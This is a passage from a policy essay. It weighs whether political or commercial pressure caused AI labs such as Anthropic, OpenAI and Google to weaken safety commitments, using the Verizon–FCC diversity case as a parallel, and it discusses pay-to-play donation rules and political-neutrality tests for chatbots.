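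The FCC's reasoning is better evidence. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) on Verizon and Frontier, the FCC rejected requests from a union and other companies for conditions on service quality, staffing and emergency calls. It said that these problems had existed before the merger and so had nothing to do with it. Verizon's diversity programmes had also existed before the merger, yet the FCC discussed ending them under the deal's public benefits. In the FCC's defence, it was accepting a voluntary offer from Verizon rather than imposing a condition, and it accepted another about the treatment of contractors who build phone towers. But in *Second Supplemental Testimony of Rudolph M. Reyes* (2025), Verizon told California regulators that the diversity promises had been "material to the FCC's approval".

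Democratic senator Ed Markey accused the FCC of "weaponizing its merger authority to control speech", according to Insurance Journal's *FCC Approves Verizon Deal to Acquire Frontier After DEI Changes* (2025). Carr (2026) defended the policy in letters to Democratic members of Congress, writing that federal law requires the FCC to prevent discrimination by race or sex. That duty would justify investigating a company that had discriminated, but it is a weaker reason for linking the issue to a merger, since the FCC approved Verizon's deal without finding that the company had broken the law.

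### How close the parallel is

The closest precedent for a lab giving up a safety commitment under political pressure is Verizon giving up its diversity goals. In 2022 the company's chief executive, Hans Vestberg, called a diverse supply chain "not only the right thing to do" but also smart business. Three years later a new government was calling such policies discrimination. Verizon still defended its old policies after giving them up. Reyes testified that the company had never believed they were discriminatory.

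A lab could do the same with a safety commitment without deciding that the danger had passed. Officials would first have to portray the commitment as ideological, as David Sacks did when he accused Anthropic of a "woke AI" agenda. Labs have already weakened some of their safety pledges, though their reasons are disputed.

The law treats diversity commitments and AI safety commitments differently. Verizon could point to Supreme Court decisions and federal guidance that made some diversity policies legally risky. An employer that favours one group in hiring may face a lawsuit from a rejected applicant, but testing a model for dangerous abilities carries no comparable risk. California's SB 53 even requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

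State law also restored part of what Verizon gave up. California requires large telephone companies to report each year on their plans for buying from diverse suppliers, and the state's utilities commission also had to approve the Frontier deal. One commissioner, John Reynolds, called the end of Verizon's programmes "a harm to California's interests", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Public Utilities Commission Approves Verizon-Frontier Merger*. Broadband Breakfast's *California Public Utilities Judge Seeks Diversity Goals in Verizon Merger* reported that a judge at the commission concluded Verizon could satisfy both regulators if it made additional commitments. The commission approved the deal in January 2026 with protections for supplier diversity. California could insist on these protections because it had the power to block the deal, but it has no such power over a lab's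 contract with the Pentagon.

AI lab staff would probably defend a safety promise more strongly than a diversity programme. Verizon had only a "small number" of employees with DEI duties, and T-Mobile moved a "handful" to other work. Safety researchers are harder to replace, and many joined their labs because of the danger they study. But staff who could sway Greg Brockman over his personal donations may find it harder to resist a change the company says it needs to win a contract or release a model.

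Customers are a less certain defence. Switching chatbots takes minutes and is easier than changing telephone companies, and the QuitGPT boycott suggests that some users will do it for political reasons. But few would notice if a lab dropped a safety test. Business customers have more reason to care about tests that make a model reliable and secure, but little commercial reason to defend a ban on military surveillance, which mainly protects other people.

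Safety testing also has more support in Trump's party than diversity programmes did, as his allies' letter on vetting AI models showed. Officials are therefore more likely to demand that a lab drop a usage restriction, which no law requires it to keep, than to demand that it stop testing.

If a lab does give in to political pressure, the harm may be harder to undo than in Verizon's case. Verizon could bring back its diversity goals under another president. A lab could also restore its safety tests, but it could not recall a dangerous model that thieves had already copied.

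## Whether political pressure weakens safety commitments

Verizon's concession is easy to trace because the company put it in a letter to the FCC and won approval the next day. No such letter from an AI lab is public. Labs have weakened several safety commitments since 2023, but commercial pressure could explain the changes as well as political pressure could, because labs compete hard with one another and pay for their own safeguards. Deciding in advance what evidence would point to each cause helps to tell them apart.

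### Six ways a commitment can weaken

A lab can delete a safety commitment, narrow it with exceptions, or keep the wording and stop enforcing it. It can also keep honoring a commitment but stop mentioning it. New officials can rename the public body that tests models and change its priorities. A commitment can also lose its effect without any change by the lab if customers move to a rival that never made the same commitment.

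| Change | Expected if politics is the cause | Expected if competition or cost is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The lab drops what officials attacked, soon after the attack | The lab drops what is expensive or slows releases, whether or not officials care |
| Narrowing | The new exception permits something officials asked for | The new exception removes a safeguard that engineers couldn't build in time |
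| Non-enforcement | The lab excuses breaches by government agencies but not by other customers | The lab excuses any large customer, or keeps finding that its models don't need the costly safeguards |
| Silence | The lab stops advertising the promise but keeps the practice | The practice ends too, because silence alone saves no money |
| Renaming | New officials choose the name and give ideological reasons | The name changes because the budget or the tasks did |
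| A rival's gain | Officials move government business to the rival, and other customers stay | Customers of all kinds leave |

A lab that drops a safety restriction to win a Pentagon contract is both giving in to officials and competing for revenue. If the officials would have made the same demand of any supplier under any president, then government pressure rather than party politics has weakened the commitment.

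### The pledges to Biden

After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop, a news site for federal technology staff, asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety pledges they had made to Biden. *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and that Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI said it would work with Trump's administration as it had with Biden's, and pointed to posts in which Altman congratulated Trump. Amazon and Salesforce expressed general support for responsible AI. IBM argued in its reply against compulsory outside audits. The article gives no answer from the other seven, which included Google, Meta and Apple.

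None of the companies renounced the pledges, but most avoided reaffirming them, as one would expect if they meant to keep them but didn't want to remind Trump of a deal with Biden. Press offices also give vague answers for many other reasons, so this is only moderate evidence of political caution.

Early in 2025, Anthropic removed the pledges from the safety section of its website. After the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed, Anthropic said that it still stood by the pledges and would add a section showing how its work matched them. Anthropic may have removed them for political reasons, or because they were out of date, since it had made them to the previous administration. Cost is a less likely reason, because deleting a web page saves almost nothing. A company that was seriously afraid of the new government would probably not have reaffirmed the pledges in public.

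The pledges are also a poor test of whether labs changed their behavior. Prem Trivedi of New America, a think tank, told FedScoop that they were broad and not "game-changing commitments", and many covered work the companies were likely to do anyway. A lab that kept testing its models in 2025 may have been honoring its pledge to Biden or just protecting its product.

### The AI Safety Institute's new name

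The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that people had long used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist burdensome foreign rules on American companies.

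Politics clearly caused this change, since a new government made it and gave a political reason. But CAISI kept evaluating models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and asked for advice on how to deploy AI agents securely. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, people had expected CAISI to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then extended the testing, allowing CAISI to examine these companies' models before and after release. The Commerce Department also renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. If the new terms cover fewer dangers than the old ones, the labs' commitment to outside testing has narrowed for political reasons, but little was lost if the negotiators only updated the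 wording to match CAISI's new name.

The case of Elon Musk's xAI is evidence that political pressure can strengthen a commitment. As far as FedScoop could tell, xAI never signed the Biden pledges, yet it agreed to government testing under Trump. It did so a day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory checks before release, so it may have wanted to preempt a stricter rule.

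Partisanship may have affected who runs the tests. Axios notes that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly forced out after four days. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so Burns's past work there is an obvious possible reason for his removal. But this was one appointment, and CAISI signed the agreements under Fall.

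### Google's rules on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company responded with a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025, two weeks after Trump took office, it removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer ruled out weapons.

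Google had commercial reasons to drop its list of prohibited AI uses whoever won the election, although the date of the change suggests politics. It had wanted more defence work for years, and under Biden it had won a place on the contract that replaced JEDI. OpenAI had dropped its own general ban on military uses in January 2024, while Biden was still president, and American defence agencies began using Claude that year.

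No public evidence shows that anyone in the new administration asked for the change. Trump's victory may have influenced only the timing, because the White House criticizes a company less for loosening a rule the president dislikes. Hassabis has warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, and he cited such a race to explain dropping the list.

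### Anthropic's promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which was among the most demanding that any lab had made. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model. It also promises that if every competitor near the frontier can make a strong case that its models are safe, Anthropic will wait until it can match them. Protecting model weights against theft by foreign states is now only a recommendation for the industry. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

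The timing of the new policy looks suspicious because Anthropic published it on the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, links the two events in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion*, writing that Anthropic "quietly scrapped" its binding principles during its clash with Trump. However, the company announced the change in a public post.

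The ultimatum is unlikely to have caused the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, published a long defence of it the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), in which he says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. The Pentagon did not ask for "all lawful uses" until the previous autumn.

Anthropic had also begun loosening the promise while Biden was president. Its original 2023 policy let it relax its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the October 2024 version broadened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025. The two labs had very different relations with Trump but made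 much the same change, as one would expect if competition were the cause.

Dropping the promise also didn't give the administration anything it is known to have wanted. The Pentagon had complained about how it could use Claude, not about when Anthropic might stop training new models. A company trying to appease Hegseth would have given up its restrictions on surveillance and weapons. It would also have had little reason to promise, as Anthropic did in the same announcement, proposals for a "regulatory ladder", meaning government rules that become stricter as the risks grow.

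The delay that Anthropic's old policy would have required explains more of the change than political pressure does. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that Anthropic would by then have to protect its models against government-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down just as much. The research institute RAND had described the highest level of security as "currently not possible" for any company.

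A company can also weaken a promise this demanding by not enforcing it. Someone at Anthropic had to decide whether each model had crossed a threshold, knowing that a "yes" could halt the company's work. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the temptation. This pressure came from the promise itself and would have existed under any president.

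Anthropic had narrowed a different part of the policy in May 2025, the month it put stricter safeguards into effect. The policy's change log shows that it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the new security standard. Anthropic's stated reason was that the dangers in question did not depend much on such thefts. Karnofsky adds that stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. The exclusion fits the pattern expected if cost weakens commitments, and no government official is known to have asked for it.

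Karnofsky designed the new policy and works for Anthropic, so he has reason to prefer blaming design flaws over fear of the government. But he also admits to pressures that make the company look worse, and other accounts are consistent with his. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, found the Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, oversimplified but not wrong.

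Politics did matter more broadly, because governments had not required similar safeguards of every lab. Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that they eventually would, which would have let it keep its promise without falling behind. Its complaint about an "anti-regulatory political climate" was therefore about the lack of such a requirement. Karnofsky thought this climate was not new, and Congress had not passed a requirement under Biden either.

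The competitive argument has also persisted past the worst of the dispute with the Pentagon. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the documents for Anthropic's planned share offering that the company still won't slow down frontier development unless the rest of the industry does.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

The Pentagon's contracts provide much better evidence that government pressure can weaken a commitment. In autumn 2025, Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions on military customers after the Department of War asked it to, which is almost exactly what political narrowing would look like. Competition may have contributed, since other labs wanted the same business, but Anthropic is not known to have offered these concessions before the department demanded them.

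OpenAI's agreement, reached within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, dealt with the same two uses on different terms.

| | Terms Anthropic insisted on | Terms OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where lawful | No mass domestic surveillance, with reference to current law |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, even where lawful | No directing of autonomous weapons, with reference to current law and policy |
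| Other limits | None, after the concessions of autumn 2025 | No high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" |
| If the law becomes looser | The restriction stays | OpenAI says that today's standards still apply |
| Enforcement | By contract only, with no view of how the department used Claude | Cloud only, with OpenAI's safety software and cleared staff |

OpenAI's terms were in some respects easier to enforce. But limits tied to current law mainly forbid what the government has already banned itself from doing, so the contract leaves open the gaps in the law that had worried Anthropic. Critics cited by Axios said the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

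The department's "any lawful use" rule left OpenAI little room to ask for limits that went far beyond the law. This is good evidence that the government shaped the terms, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had wanted stricter ones. According to Gregory, Altman conceded that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", but he was referring to how quickly OpenAI had stepped in.

Gregory describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. If both labs keep their restrictions, the restrictions may survive. But each fears that the other will give way and win the contracts, so both have a reason to give way. In an ordinary market, no single party creates this dilemma, but Gregory argues that here the government maintains it by deciding who gets the money. The government could end the dilemma by accepting the restrictions.

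Karnofsky rejects the comparison for pauses in development because he thinks some companies just behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause only as a chance to get ahead. Gregory's account is more convincing for military contracts, but it predicts that Anthropic would eventually have given way too. Anthropic did not, which suggests that a lab has more at stake than the contract.

### What Anthropic lost by refusing

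Anthropic knew the likely consequences of keeping its two restrictions, because Hegseth had told Amodei about them three days before the deadline. The department formally notified the company on 5 March that it had been designated a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported.

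Customers outside government did not abandon Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon's terms. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store in the days that followed. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reports that the company's annualised revenue reached $47 billion, up from $10 billion the year before. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. Anthropic's better models probably explain most of this growth, so the figures don't prove that refusing was profitable. But they show that OpenAI gained mainly in government work, as one would expect if officials, not ordinary customers, were penalising Anthropic's restrictions.

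A poorer lab might have decided differently. Mowshowitz calculates from the offering documents that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October. A start-up that depended on one defence contract could not have waited months for a court to rule.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, warns that the company may be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" because of its positions on AI safety. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes this warning. A Form S-1 describes a company's business and risks, and a company must publish one before it first sells shares to the public in the United States.

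*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks it could face investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government contracts, or unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. The filing also mentions an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the possible return of export controls, and antitrust scrutiny of Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. It does not mention Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" the month before.

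In its S-1, Anthropic also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court, because customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* had reported in March that the company expected the designation to have little impact on its business.

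Companies deliberately exaggerate dangers in share-offering documents because investors can sue over a risk the company failed to mention, but not over one that never came true. Anthropic's warnings fill about 94 of 300 pages. The passage on political targeting is therefore weak evidence of what the government will do, but better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders consider possible, since several of the threats it lists had already happened.

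According to the argument about partisan alignment, expecting punishment is enough to weaken a lab's commitments. Anthropic clearly expects punishment, but it told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. Outside shareholders would find it hard to make the company quieter, because the founders will jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions. This evidence covers only what Anthropic says in public, and the company could keep up its advocacy but still ask for less in its next contract negotiation.

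### Whether some commitments should give way

An elected government may have good reasons to object to a lab's rules. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a private company, and officers shouldn't have to wonder during an operation whether a supplier approves of it. Labs also make mistakes, and a lab that never revised its promises under criticism would keep even the worst ones. Karnofsky argues that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but that not every policy change should be hard.

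A lab that refuses to sell to the government cannot block a policy if the government can buy from another lab. Techdirt's *AI Bros Wanted Trump* (2026) points out that Anthropic was willing to work with the military and objected to only two uses. The department announced a replacement the same day and moved most of its AI work within four months, so Anthropic did not stop it from doing anything for long. The case for letting elected officials decide would be stronger if one lab had a model that nobody else could match, because its refusal could then prevent the government from carrying out a lawful policy.

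How much weight a government's objection deserves also depends on the purpose of the commitment. Limits on surveillance mainly protect citizens from their own government, so that government's objection is a poor reason to remove them. Elected officials have a stronger claim to decide how much risk a weapon system may carry, because they are accountable for the war. Their claim is stronger still over matters that affect only their own offices, such as the tone of a chatbot that civil servants use.

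How officials get their way matters just as much. Congress can change the law after a public debate, and a department can explain to a lab why a restriction endangers soldiers. A lab that changes its mind for such reasons may end up with a better rule. Hegseth's threat to cut Anthropic off from the department's partners gave the company no new reason to think that autonomous weapons were reliable. Gregory fears that governments will make safeguards hard to keep by calling them "woke", so that removing them looks like a correction. The department got most of what it wanted from Anthropic in the autumn by asking as a customer, without needing that label.

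### How strong the causal evidence is

For each change, the table shows how strong the evidence is that political pressure of any kind caused it, and whether the pressure was partisan, meaning that it depended on which party a lab seemed to support.

| Commitment | What changed | Political pressure as the cause | Partisan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges to Biden | Most companies avoided reaffirming them; Anthropic removed them from a web page, then stood by them | Moderate for the silence, weak for any change in practice | Possibly, since the pledges bore a Democrat's name |
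| Testing by the government | New name and remit in 2025, more labs tested in 2026 | Strong, in both directions | Partly, in the change of name |
| Google's exclusion of weapons | Deleted | Weak, resting mostly on the date | No sign of it |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Replaced by a conditional promise | Weak for threats, moderate for the lack of regulation | No sign of it |
| Most of Anthropic's military restrictions | Given up in autumn 2025 | Strong | Weak evidence, since the department wanted the same from everyone |
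| Anthropic's last two restrictions | Kept | Pressure strong, but without effect so far | Partly, in the size of the punishment |
| OpenAI's limits on military use | Tied to current law | Moderate to strong | Weak evidence, for the same reason |

The safety commitments most clearly lost were usage restrictions, and a customer's demand explains their loss without partisanship. The evidence for a partisan cause consists of smaller things, such as silence about a pledge and the removal of a web page.

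These ratings may be too low for pressure applied in private. The concessions of autumn 2025 became widely known only because the talks later failed and the dispute went to court.

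## What neutrality would require, and whether it protects

Neutrality between the parties might reduce partisan pressure on a lab, but it can't remove the pressure that comes from a customer's ordinary demands. Whether neutrality is worthwhile depends on what a lab would have to give up and on how officials have treated organisations that tried it.

Institutional neutrality is a standing rule that an organisation takes no side in party politics, whether through its speech, spending, appointments or products. A neutral lab can still testify against a bill, and a lab that never comments on politics is not neutral if it finances one party's allies. Giving to candidates of both parties, as Anthropic's employee-funded committee does, is hedging rather than neutrality, and a neutral lab would not have such a committee.

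Making peace with whoever governs is not neutral either. In March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a possible settlement in which Anthropic would accept terms on lawful use and donate to Trump Accounts, the administration's investment accounts for children. Such a gift might have ended the dispute with the Pentagon, but Democrats could later have held it against the company.

### The Kalven Report

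The University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967) is the best-known case for institutional neutrality. A faculty committee led by the law professor Harry Kalven wrote the two-page report when opponents of the Vietnam War were pressing the university to take a stand. The committee argued that a university exists to discover and teach, which requires members who are free to disagree. It said a university can't adopt a collective view on a public question without censuring the members who reject it. The university should therefore be "the home and sponsor of critics" and not a critic itself, while professors and students remain free to campaign as individuals.

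The committee allowed two exceptions. The university must defend itself when society threatens its mission or freedom of inquiry. It also can't avoid acting as an institution when it owns property or accepts money, and in rare cases it should ask whether these activities conflict with "paramount social values". George Stigler, an economist on the committee, rejected the second exception. He wanted the university to act honourably as an employer and owner, but never to use those roles to promote moral or political values.

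Casey and Ginsburg (2024) acknowledge in *Kalven For Corporations* that the argument from dissent is weaker for companies, because a mining company doesn't need internal disagreement in the way a university does. They recommend a similar policy for another reason. Once a company has commented on some public events, people treat its silence about the next one as a position. If it has announced a general rule against commenting beforehand, it can point to the rule. They would still let a company speak about matters that directly affect its ability to operate.

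A safety law such as California's SB 53 clearly fits that exception, because it determines what a lab must publish and report. It fits the Kalven Report's own exception less well, because that exception is defensive. A lab whose mission is to develop AI safely could use the Kalven exception to oppose a ban on safety testing or a government demand to remove safeguards, but no lab needed SB 53 to test its own models. A lab could reply that it can't stay careful for long unless its rivals do too, which is close to the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause.

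That reply would allow too much. Energy prices, chip exports, immigration and copyright all affect whether a lab can pursue its mission, so a lab could campaign on all of them and would hardly be restricted. A narrower rule would let a lab argue only for or against measures that change what it must do with its models. For example, the lab could support a safety bill, but not the re-election of the legislator who wrote it.

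### Speech

Under that rule, a lab could still publish its test results, testify before committees chaired by either party, criticise a bill in detail, sue the government and say that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. It could not endorse candidates, call a party dangerous or praise a president to prove its loyalty. Dario Amodei's October 2025 statement would have partly complied. His support for Trump's AI Action Plan was a view on policy, but he presented it in a list of ways Anthropic had helped the administration.

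The Kalven Report leaves individuals free to speak, which works because few people mistake a professor's opinion for the university's. Because people do mistake a chief executive's opinion for the company's, a lab's neutrality rule would have to cover the few people who seem to speak for the lab, but it could leave researchers free to speak.

Disney's experience shows what can happen to a company that tries to stay silent without a rule. In 2022, as Florida was passing a law that restricted teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity, Disney's chief executive, Bob Chapek, at first said nothing in public. When employees complained, he told them that corporate statements "do very little to change outcomes or minds". After the complaints grew, he said Disney had opposed the bill all along. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, attacked the company in a fundraising message, and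 the state took measures that Disney challenged in court as retaliation. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in January 2024.

A rule adopted earlier would have given Chapek a better answer for his employees, though it might not have satisfied them. The same problem is worse for labs, because their researchers can easily find work elsewhere.

### Money

Two American rules on political donations show what a binding promise about money could look like. One bans donations by federal contractors from the start of negotiations or the call for proposals until the work is finished. In *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), the full D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the ban. According to a summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the judges accepted that the ban guards against trading contracts for money and helps ensure that contracts are awarded on merit. The ruling covered only individual contractors who give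 to federal candidates or parties, but super PACs may not take contractors' money either, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* explains.

OpenAI's assurance that it has given nothing to candidates or super PACs is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because, as a federal contractor, it was probably barred from giving. The ban may also help explain why Anthropic said its gifts to Public First Action could not be used to influence elections.

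The ban has a large gap, because a contractor's employees may give their own money, as may the spouses of individual contractors, as the FEC's *Federal government contractors* confirms. A corporation's officers and shareholders may also give. The ban therefore didn't cover the gifts from OpenAI's president and his wife, which did most to give the company a party label.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, closed a similar gap for investment advisers in 2010. Simpson Thacher's *The Advisers Act Pay-to-Play Rule* (2026) explains the rule. It applies when an adviser's executives, or the staff who seek government business, give more than a small sum to a state or local official who can influence which adviser a government hires. That government then may not pay the firm for advice for two years. The limit is $350 per election if the donor can vote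 for the official and $150 otherwise.

The SEC doesn't have to prove that the donor wanted anything in return. The rule also covers some gifts that people made before joining the firm, so an adviser can't avoid it by hiring a recent donor. In 2024 one firm paid a $95,000 penalty over a $7,150 gift that a new employee had made months before joining, even though the employee had got the money back.

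The pay-to-play rule seems to have changed behaviour. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *US SEC eases pay-to-play rule as Canada holds a tighter line* cites research by a former SEC examiner, which found that the share of firms with significant public pension business that donated to state candidates fell by half. This doesn't show that governments then chose advisers more fairly, but fewer donations alone would help a lab that wanted to look neutral.

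On 3 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. Hong, Ricciardelli and Rosen (2026), in *SEC Proposes Rescission of Investment Adviser Pay-to-Play Rule*, report the SEC's main complaints that a two-year loss of income is out of proportion to small, often accidental gifts, and that many firms have responded by forbidding their employees to donate at all, which raises free-speech concerns. Covington's *SEC Proposes to Repeal Longstanding Pay-to-Play Restrictions on Investment Advisers* (2026) expected financial staff to donate more if the proposal succeeds.

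A lab could avoid these faults with a political donation rule that binds only founders, directors, senior executives and the people who deal with government, and that sets the limit in thousands of dollars instead of hundreds. The rule would have to cover donations to super PACs, which received the largest gifts, and probably donations by spouses, since the Brockmans gave as a couple. A donor who broke it could lose any role in government business for two years, which would hurt the donor more than the company.

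California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, so a lab would struggle to impose such a rule on staff. Founders and directors could more easily agree to it voluntarily. But they would give up a real freedom, and a billionaire who believes the next election will decide how AI develops may refuse.

A lab that stops donating also leaves its opponents' spending unopposed, which Anthropic gave as its reason for donating. Casey and Ginsburg see a similar problem with corporate statements, where each company would find it easier to stay silent if the others did too. They suggest that a business association could recommend a common rule. But their proposal would not restrict donations, because they treat political donations as part of a company's operations, so a lab that adopted it unchanged could stay silent about elections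 while still helping to fund them.

### Appointments

A lab can recruit without regard to party or try to keep a balance between the parties, as Anthropic has. In 2025 it created a national security advisory council, which Anthropic (2025) called bipartisan and which includes Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator. In February 2026 Chris Liddell joined its board. Anthropic noted that he had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. In August the company made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, 2026). Cuéllar is a former justice of California's Supreme Court who had worked in Barack Obama's White House.

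Anthropic also spent 344 per cent more on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the subjects included supply-chain risk and acceptable-use policies. By July it had spent more in six months than in all of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) adds that its lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. In October the company announced a programme for the 2028 presidential race, which aims to reach "every serious candidate and elected official, in both parties", as quoted in Forlini's *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (2026).

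The briefings for candidates come closest to neutrality, if every candidate hears the same thing. Lobbying can be neutral on that condition too. Liddell's appointment is harder to judge, because his business career would qualify him for most boards, but his White House experience was also useful to a company in trouble with Trump. One way to tell neutral recruitment from hedging is to ask whether the lab would have hired the same person if the other party had been in power.

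Balancing appointments by party did not protect Anthropic. Two weeks after Liddell joined the board, Trump ordered every federal agency to drop the company's products. David Sacks had already accused it of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Such balancing also encourages each party to count its appointees. A lab might do better to bar anyone who deals with government from campaign work while in the job, whichever party they once served.

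### Products

Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Its main example of an ideology to keep out is "diversity, equity and inclusion". Developers can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the instructions and tests they use. A future Democratic president could keep the order's structure but name conservative ideas instead, so a lab that adjusted its models to fit the current definition of neutrality might have to adjust them again in 2029.

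The labs have their own tests of political slant. Anthropic published one in November 2025 that gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as arguments for and against the same policy. Another AI model judges whether both sides got equally good answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the labs' tests for considering only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, and for not asking people what they think of the answers.

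Their own definition of neutrality is based on people's approval. Suppose two groups disagree about an issue, and each gives an answer an average approval score from 0 to 1. An answer is efficient if no other answer would please one group more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the efficient one with the smallest gap between the two groups' scores. Without the efficiency condition, an answer that everybody disliked equally would count as neutral.

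The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue they adapted ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to highly charged. They collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Five were the ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about reasonable disagreement. Then 7,434 Americans each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it.

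| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues where it was efficient | Issues where it was the most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

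Liberals liked the ordinary answers of every model except Grok more than conservatives did. Grok's tiny gap between the two groups doesn't show that it is neutral, because on nearly every issue another answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. GPT had the largest gap of the five models, but it also wrote the balanced answers, so its slant comes from how it answers by default rather than from an inability to be fair.

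People's approval was about 0.75 for answers that argued their own side and less than 10 per cent lower for balanced answers. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26 per cent for conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent for liberals on moving police funds to social services. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

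This evidence is encouraging for a lab that wants to avoid a party label, but it has a serious gap. The participants judged answers without knowing who had made them, whereas a politician who dislikes a lab knows which answers are its own. The researchers also left out disputes about facts, even though a president may call a factual answer biased.

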